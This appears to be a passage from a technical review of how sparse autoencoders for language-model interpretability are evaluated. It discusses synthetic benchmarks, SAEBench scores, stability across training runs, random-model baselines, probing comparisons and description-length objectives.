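*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) looked for latents that have the same direction as a feature but don't respond to it. Bal first trained a tiny network to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, and the network kept only the 22 most important. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if a latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

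With $k=4$, the SAEs recovered all 22 features. With $k=13$, the reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but the SAEs recovered only 11% of the features on average. The SAEs with the lower error had too many active latents, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a problem when there were too few.

Bal next gave the network inputs containing one feature at a time and checked whether the closest latent fired. In the original run with $k=13$, it never fired for 17 of the 22 features. The paper's abstract describes these as features that had passed the 0.90 threshold, but only about 11% passed it, so most of the 17 can't have had a good match. A fairer count comes from a later run, which fixed the order of the calculations so that others could repeat it exactly. In that run, the closest latent never fired for 3 of the 18 recovered features with $k=13$ and 2 of the 22 with $k=4$.

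Those last two features matched their latents almost perfectly, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 once the sign was ignored. The network had stored each of them in the opposite direction to another feature. For example, if one feature is (1, 0) and another is (−1, 0), a latent pointing along (1, 0) matches both when we ignore the sign. But an SAE latent's activation can't be negative, so it fires for the first feature and never for the second. When Bal forced such a latent to a negative value, the feature it had missed appeared in the network's output, so the latent could be used to change that feature even though it couldn't detect it.

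This is partly a fault in the scoring. A score that kept the sign would have rejected both matches, and one-to-one pairing would have prevented one latent from counting for two features. The test also looked only at the closest latent, so another of the 128 might have fired for the missing feature. Bal applied the same check to a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven latents never fired when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens.

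### From synthetic data to language models

Synthetic tests are better at exposing failures than at establishing success. If an SAE misses features that really are sparse, additive directions, we have little reason to trust the same method on a language model, whose features may be more complicated. If it finds them, that success may not carry over to data that breaks the test's assumptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how strongly they correlate and overlap, so synthetic data can't be reliably matched to a real model on these properties.

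SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models. Matryoshka SAEs have better latents despite worse reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct better but have worse latents, and supervised probes beat SAEs at detecting concepts. The benchmark is therefore a plausible place to look for the causes of these patterns, although they could have different causes in a real model.

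Synthetic data can also test the scores that researchers use on real models, because an SAE built from the true features should do well on them. Chanin did this for several scores from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Sparse probing generally ranked SAEs in a similar order to MCC, but it didn't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A score for removing misleading correlations was less reliable. Its correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data, so a conclusion drawn from one synthetic dataset may not hold even for another.

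### Partly random autoencoders on real activations

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing true features with a different kind of comparison. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside SAEs that could learn only some of their parts. If a score measures whether an SAE has learned the right features, the ordinary SAEs should do much better. They used three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, but the encoder learns.
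- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, but the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5.

| Score | Ordinary | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
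|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions of the latents predicted where the latents would fire with accuracy 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match ordinary ones and that current scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

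The restricted versions fell short of matching ordinary SAEs in some of these results. The paper's main comparison uses whichever restricted version did best on each score, and no single version kept up with the ordinary SAEs on all of them. Across two models, three layers and several versions, the ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. The frozen decoder also contained some information about the real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution fitted to them.

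Directions in the soft-frozen version can still move partway toward true features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can be 0.8 times that value plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so its similarity to a true feature could reach about 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, which rules out a close match but not a substantial partial one. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a true feature, the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the score for editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

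The editing score averages success on two tests, for example whether replacing latents makes the model place Paris in Japan and whether the model still associates the city with French. An edit that changes nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5. In layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, a restricted SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and the ordinary SAE scored only 0.527. The score barely separates a working SAE from a useless one in that layer, so similar scores there are little evidence about the features.

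The scores still don't prove that an SAE has recovered the true features. The descriptions, in particular, were almost as good for the soft-frozen SAE as for the ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, but they do judge TopK itself. Restricted TopK SAEs also stayed competitive on Gemma, which they take as a sign that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artifact. But if these scores can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

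### Supervised dictionaries

A real task can sometimes provide a substitute for the true features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this and found that it depends on which name appears once, which appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

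Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from these three attributes. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximate any activation as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \bar{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{single name}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{repeated name}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{order}},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the overall average. To change Mary to Alice, they subtract the vector for Mary and add the one for Alice. The edit succeeds if the model makes the same prediction as it does with the real activation from a sentence about Alice.

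An SAE might represent the same information with different latents, so Makelov and colleagues didn't require its directions to match theirs. They edited activations by removing one latent and adding another, then measured how often the edit succeeded and how much of the activation it replaced. Without the second measurement, an SAE with one latent for each combination of names and order could score well because each edit would swap the entire activation, even though the SAE hadn't separated the attributes.

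SAEs with a plain L1 penalty reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but they were much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Good reconstruction again didn't guarantee useful latents. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random values was significantly worse at editing than fully trained SAEs, consistent with the fully frozen decoder's low editing score on Gemma. A test built on a well-understood task can therefore detect at least some of what training adds.

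The choice of attributes limits how good the supervised dictionary can be. Makelov and colleagues could choose theirs because other researchers had already studied this task in detail and the sentences all follow a few templates. The good results also came from SAEs trained only on such sentences. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text, which is closer to normal practice, reconstructed the task's activations poorly and were even worse at editing.

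## Do lower losses bring better features in real language models?

Researchers understand few tasks well enough to build a supervised dictionary like the one Makelov and colleagues built, so they usually rely on less direct evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that such evidence might support: that an SAE recovers a specified structure (recoverability), has latents that people can understand (interpretability), matches computations in the model (faithfulness), or helps with a task (utility). An SAE can succeed at one of these and fail at another, and it can pass each of the usual tests without having the right features.

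| Test | What a pass supports | How wrong latents could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stability: retraining gives the same latents | The data and the training method largely determine the latents. | Training favours the same wrong latents each time. |
| Interpretability: a description predicts where a latent fires | The latent responds to a pattern that someone can describe. | The pattern is in the text, but the model doesn't use it. |
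| Intervention: editing a latent changes the output as predicted | The model responds to that direction. | The edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use. |
| Usefulness: the SAE improves results on a task | The latents carry information the task needs. | The latents only correlate with the model's own variables. |

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example of the third problem, in which an edit combined two components of an activation. The first tracked a concept but had no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer as predicted, but it did so by activating the second component.

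### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a broad comparison in *SAEBench*. They trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160m, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They used seven kinds of SAE: plain L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like L0. They ran up to eight tests on each SAE.

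| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often the main latents for a first letter miss words that other latents cover |
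| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact about a city, such as its country, but not its language |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |

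If reconstruction at a fixed sparsity were a good guide to the other tests, the ranking on the first test would carry over to them. It partly did, since plain L1 SAEs had the worst loss recovered and every other kind beat them on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

The newer designs ranked differently on reconstruction than on the other tests. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and P-annealing. But Matryoshka SAEs generally did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing in the L0 range from 40 to 200. P-annealing SAEs also beat Gated SAEs on absorption, despite their worse reconstruction. A later update to the *SAEBench* announcement (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adds that the designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction were often hard to tell apart on the other tests.

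Widening an SAE reliably lowers its error, and the conflict was clearer here. From 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every kind of SAE. Absorption got worse for every kind, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most.

Poor training can even improve an SAE's score. In the first release of the benchmark, plain L1 SAEs seemed to have less absorption than the others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training recipe, plain L1 SAEs had the most. The researchers believe the earlier L1 SAEs avoided absorption because so many of their latents were dead.

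### Can the tests detect an improvement?

Chanin later checked six of the tests, including a newer version of sparse probing, and advises against using SCR and TPP at all. Both tests can be run with different numbers of latents removed. With 500 removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data, with 10 latents removed, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Matryoshka's lead on these two tests is therefore weak evidence, but its lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing still counts.

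Some scores are also very noisy. Chanin scored one public SAE five times, changing only the random choices made during testing. With 50 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.094, and two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably told apart. For the newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, a difference of 0.004 was enough when it used one latent.

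To see whether the tests could guide small design choices, Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Chanin could confidently tell the variants apart on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the others, including TPP with 10 latents removed, a different variant scored best for each random start. Researchers may keep optimising the loss partly because it reliably reflects small changes, while most of the tests closer to what they care about do not.

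### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested stability by training two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160m. Both SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

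Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters embedded in longer words. Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but any single SAE evidently misses some interpretable latents.

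The theory of atomic features explains some of this, because it guarantees recovery only for common features. No other SAE shared the latents that fired least often. However, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that all nine SAEs had in common, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

Several changes that can lower an SAE's reconstruction error also made its latents less consistent between runs. Wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents can reconstruct activations more accurately, but their latents overlapped less between runs. TopK SAEs usually have lower error than L1 SAEs, but their latents also overlapped less, even at the same sparsity. Longer training was the exception and increased the overlap.

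### Different dictionary sizes

The number of latents also changes what an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. The average error fell from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest, while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. They wanted to know whether the larger SAEs had found new features or only divided up the old ones.

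Their first method, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller SAE.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, add the latent to the smaller SAE. This usually lowers the error, which suggests that the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent.
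3. If the similarity is higher, adding the latent would usually represent the same information twice and raise the error. Remove the similar latents from the smaller SAE and put the new one in their place.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, average error was higher than at other times by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. The smaller SAE was missing something specific about that phrase. Other latents in larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents.

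To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They gave it the 49,152 directions from one of the larger SAEs, and it represented each with about four of its own 2,304 latents. It decomposed the direction for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

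They then gave a language model only the descriptions of these parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five options. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of similar size, as we would expect if large SAEs combine what small ones keep separate.

These results are good evidence that no SAE size gives latents that are both complete and indivisible, but weaker evidence that the parts are the real features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It is also trained to give sparse descriptions, so it could find parts because they make its descriptions sparser, just as the larger SAE found combinations.

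### More training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on stability. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. The number of training steps and all other settings stayed the same. The table shows the share of latents on Gemma 2 2B that matched the 500-million reference, under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a match.

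| Activations | L1 SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

This change barely affected most of the SAEBench scores. For one L1 SAE with about 16,000 latents, going from 5 million to 500 million activations raised loss recovered from 0.993 to 0.995 and the automated interpretability score from 0.703 to 0.712. A researcher who looked only at these numbers would conclude that the two versions were nearly interchangeable.

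These percentages may be generous because the SAEs probably started from the same random weights, which makes agreement easier. In two of the three example pairs of matched latents that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data will bring two dictionaries together if, among other conditions, the loss has only one best dictionary and training finds it. Neither condition is known to hold for a language model.

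They also varied which activations the SAE was trained on. Choosing activations that were as different from one another as possible made reconstruction worse than choosing the same number at random, but it improved automated interpretability, a measure of how easy the latents are to describe, in 79% of comparisons.

### Interpretable latents in random models

Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the SAE at random values. Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its SAE has no learned features to find.

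In Heap and colleagues' version of automated interpretability, a language model uses a latent's description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate it. For the largest model, latents from the trained and random versions scored about the same. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. Latents from this control scored close to chance, so the test can detect a complete absence of structure.

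The likely reason is that text has structure of its own. Even a random network gives the same word a similar activation each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires on that word. The description "fires on the word *rabbit*" is then accurate and earns a high score. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. Latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which fits the idea that these layers represent more abstract things, but the average score did not reflect this difference.

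Reconstruction was often similar too, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the activations contain anything the model learned. The sparsity term has the same limitation, because an SAE can find a sparse and accurate description of activations whose structure comes only from the input.

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The gap in scores was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap for single-layer models. When Karvonen and colleagues tested trained and random versions of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the trained version scored significantly higher on most tests, but not on TPP. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a latent has a describable pattern, but we need a comparison with a random model to show that the pattern depends on training.

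### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can also test whether SAEs help with practical work. If latents correspond to a model's concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests this on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. It compares classifiers trained on up to 128 SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B with five standard methods that use the model's activations directly.

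Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved results on new test data. This avoided favouring SAEs by luck, as trying many and reporting only the best would have done. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 questions, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs also gave no meaningful average gain when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal in size. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE classifiers did worse when some labels were wrong and when the test texts differed from the training texts.

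A latent can score well by detecting particular words rather than the concept they express. For example, one latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French translations of the same sentences, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier Anthropic study reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers that read every token of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found something similar. The SAEs' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they read every token, but the competing methods still read only the last one. When those methods could also use the whole text, the SAEs won only 8.7% of the time.

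Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, when reconstruction at a given sparsity improved considerably. Newer designs did slightly better at classification, but the trend was not statistically significant. Two of the researchers suggest in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

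In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Partly because of this, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, although several of its members had helped develop Gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

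SAEs have also performed worse than simpler methods at steering, which means editing activations to change what a model writes. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between activations for different languages scored 84.5, while doing the same with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

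These results are better evidence about how useful SAEs are than about whether they find features. A classifier given an SAE's latents can't have more information than one given the original activation, and it usually has less. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary classifiers. The French example is better evidence about features, because a specific latent fails to track the concept in its description.

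### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong kind of problem. In each case, the researcher names a concept in advance, then detects, adds or removes it. Someone who can name a concept can also collect examples and train a classifier, or put an instruction in the prompt. An SAE should be more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, because it supplies a long list of candidates without needing labelled data.

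Their evidence comes from two lines of work. In the first, researchers used SAEs to look for concepts that predict which news headlines attract readers or which party a speech in Congress came from. Candidate concepts included protest in headlines and criticism of Congress for inaction in speeches. In the second, researchers at Anthropic used closely related methods to study what a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of verse. Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite some newer positive results with known concepts, so they don't treat the division as absolute.

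Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments give this defence some support. One latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences also fired on many that a standard dataset labelled as grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label in 25% of cases. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the majority verdict more often than ordinary logistic regression did. Using another latent, the researchers found that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end with a full stop.

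The researchers later found that logistic regression could have led them to both discoveries. The SAE's advantage was partly convenience, since descriptions of its latents were already online. But an SAE can also offer many separate candidates, while a single classifier gives only one direction, which may mix several cues.

A latent can help researchers discover patterns in data even if it doesn't match a feature of the language model. If a latent suggests that headlines about protest attract readers, a researcher can test this on new headlines, whether or not the model treats "protest" as a unit. Using an SAE to discover what the model itself computes is harder, because the researcher must show by intervention that the model uses the concept. Instability between runs also makes a failed search less informative. If a third of an SAE's latents are missing from eight others trained on the same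 data, finding no latent for deception in one SAE is little evidence that the model has no such feature.

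## Can description length or other assumptions about activations supply a better objective?

Most tests of a finished SAE are too noisy or too slow to train against, so researchers have also looked for a better quantity to optimise. One candidate is description length, an idea from data compression. If an SAE has found real structure in a model's activations, we should be able to use it to describe them more concisely. Other candidates rely on assumptions about activations, such as that a topic lasts for several tokens, or that words can describe what an activation contains.

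### Counting bits

According to the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model of some data is the one that lets us send the data in the fewest bits, counting the bits for the model itself. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the idea to two proposals, from 1968 and 1978. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) writes the quantity to minimise as

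$$|H| + |D:H| ,$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the model and $|D:H|$ is the length of the data once the receiver has the model. Memorising the data shortens the second term but lengthens the first.

For an SAE, the model is the decoder and the data are the activations. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 32 are active on each token, and that activations have 4,096 dimensions. A sender who uses 8 bits per number has four things to transmit:

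| Part | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active | $\log_2\binom{16384}{32}$ | 330 |
| Their sizes | 32 × 8 | 256 |
| A correction for the remaining error | $4096 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ | 2,048 if $\sigma^2 = 2\delta$ |
| A share of the dictionary | 16,384 × 4,096 × 8, divided by the number of tokens | 0.07 for 8 billion tokens |

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the SAE's error in each dimension, and $\delta$ is the squared error per dimension that the receiver will accept. The formula assumes Gaussian errors. If $\sigma^2$ is below $\delta$, the sender can skip the correction.

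Description length puts sparsity, dictionary size and precision on one scale. Dropping one active latent saves about 17 bits, 9 for its name and 8 for its size. Doubling the dictionary adds 32 bits, one for each active latent's name, so it shortens the description only if the SAE can then use at least two fewer active latents per token. Storing sizes with 7 bits instead of 8 also saves 32 bits, which is worthwhile if correcting the extra rounding error takes fewer bits than that. The ordinary loss doesn't penalize a wider dictionary.

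### Why the first attempt favoured dense codes

The total-information measure that Bricken and colleagues abandoned in 2023 was a count of this kind, and it could favour SAEs with hundreds of active latents over sparser ones. In the arithmetic above, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 160 adds about 1,990 bits for names and sizes. If this also halves the squared error, it saves half a bit in each of the 4,096 dimensions, or 2,048 bits. The denser SAE's description is then shorter, although a person has to read five times as many latents on every token.

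The idea had looked better on synthetic data. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) mention an earlier Anthropic experiment in which entropy, a measure of information, "bounced" at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features. Real activations may contain a lot of variation that no sparse set of features explains, and a measure of total information rewards an SAE for capturing that variation too.

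### MDL-SAEs

Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid paying for the error by fixing it in advance. The researcher chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, keeps only the SAEs whose loss is below it, and picks the one with the shortest description:

$$\text{MDL}_\varepsilon(\mathbf{x}) = \min \big(|\mathbf{z}|_{\text{bits}} + |\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \text{Loss}(\mathbf{x},\hat{\mathbf{x}}) < \varepsilon .$$

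Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the set of latent activations and $\text{Dec}$ is the decoder. The loss can be the reconstruction error, or the damage to the language model's predictions when the SAE's copy replaces the activation. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data its share is negligible. If $B$ is the number of bits per size and $D$ the number of latents, the rest is at most about

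$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

A short description can be hard to read, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require "independent additivity", meaning that a person can understand each latent separately and combine the explanations. Any SAE whose decoder adds up fixed directions satisfies this on the decoder's side, but its individual latents may still not make sense.

The paper illustrates the bound with a public SAE for GPT-2, which has 65 of its 25,000 latents active per token. With 7 bits for the size of each active latent, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. A third option is a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that one latent is always enough. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its own formula gives only about 2,006.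 With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE somewhat, because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are exact.

Their main experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and sparsities to about the same test error, 0.015, then rounded the activation sizes to roughly 5 bits, which barely changed the error. Narrow, dense SAEs learned small fragments of digits, while very wide, sparse ones learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Choosing the SAE with the lowest L0 would have selected one that memorised whole digits.

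The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the strokes by eye, and MNIST has no list of true features to check them against. The GPT-2 figures compare one SAE with two extremes, so they don't show that choosing the SAE with the shortest description gives better latents in a language model.

### Splitting, absorption and the choice of code

Description length can also penalise an SAE for making a separate latent for every combination of features. Suppose that features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each feature, or three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare how many bits each version needs to specify which latents are on, coding each latent separately at its entropy.

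| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

With these frequencies, the third latent starts to reduce the description length when the two features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs. Minimizing description length therefore favors adding latents for common combinations but not for accidental ones. It doesn't show whether the language model treats a common combination as a unit.

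Absorption is harder to fix this way. In the earlier example, words that start with S made up 25% of tokens and "short" made up 5%. The true dictionary has one latent for "starts with S" and one for "short". The merged dictionary also has a latent for "short", but its other latent is for "starts with S, except 'short'".

| Code for which latents are on | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
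| Each latent separately | 1.10 bits | 1.01 bits |
| Best joint code | 0.99 bits | 0.99 bits |

If the sender codes each latent separately, the merged dictionary has the shorter description length, just as it has the lower L1 and L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a better code for such pairs, which sends the child's state only when the parent is on. With this code, the true dictionary needs 0.99 bits, fewer than the merged dictionary needs when its latents are coded separately. They take this as a reason to build SAEs whose latents form trees. But the merged dictionary has an equally short joint code, which sends the state of the general latent only when "short" is off. The codes are equally short because the on/off pattern in either dictionary determines the pattern in the other, so both carry the same information. The true dictionary has the shorter description length only if the researcher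 has already chosen a code that suits it.

The researcher still has to make several choices, including the coding scheme. For the GPT-2 SAE, naming the 65 latents as an unordered set instead of one by one cuts the total from 1,405 bits to about 1,100. The researcher also picks the precision, usually by rounding until the error exceeds the tolerance. The tolerance takes over much of $\lambda$'s role, since it determines how much detail the SAE has to capture. Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose among trained SAEs, so every comparison requires training a series of them with the ordinary objective. They suggest putting the entropy directly into the loss but leave that to future work.

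### Later uses of description length

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each dictionary direction to the squared error and the L1 penalty. The new penalty equals the largest amount of that direction in any sample, so a direction that no sample uses adds nothing. The paper treats the three terms as the description lengths of the error, the code and the dictionary. This interpretation is loose, because doubling an amount doubles its L1 penalty but adds only about one bit to its description length.

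Description length can also help decide what kind of unit a dictionary should contain. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of directions that switch on together, so one block could hold the whole circle formed by the days of the week. If the 32 active latents in the first example formed 8 blocks of four, out of 4,096 blocks, naming them would take 81 bits instead of 330, though the sender would still have to transmit all 32 sizes.

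Fel and colleagues also found a less arbitrary way to set the tolerance. They rounded activations of the image model DINOv3 more and more coarsely until its performance on tasks began to drop. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the rounded activations kept only about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90%, so the tolerance depends on the task.

Fel and colleagues then trained 288 versions and counted all four parts of the description. When the directions within a block were at right angles, two to four directions per block gave the shortest description. When the directions were unconstrained, the best number ranged from one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. They warn that description length changes little near its minimum, and they trust the overall trend more than any exact number. Even when each block could use up to 16 directions,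 blocks used only about three on average.

On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, a block recovered 93–97% of the variance of its shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK latent. The data had the structure that blocks assume, so this mainly shows how poorly single directions capture concepts with several dimensions. In Inception v1, one block responded to curves of every orientation, whereas each SAE latent responded to only a narrow range of orientations.

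Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, are more pessimistic about compression. They measure the length of a code by its L0 and prove that requiring each latent to match one concept can never improve the best available combination of L0 and error. The requirement often makes that combination worse. In one example, an SAE has two latents for three concepts and can use both latents at once. It does better by adding the third concept to an existing latent whenever that concept is present in more than half of the cases where the latent is active.

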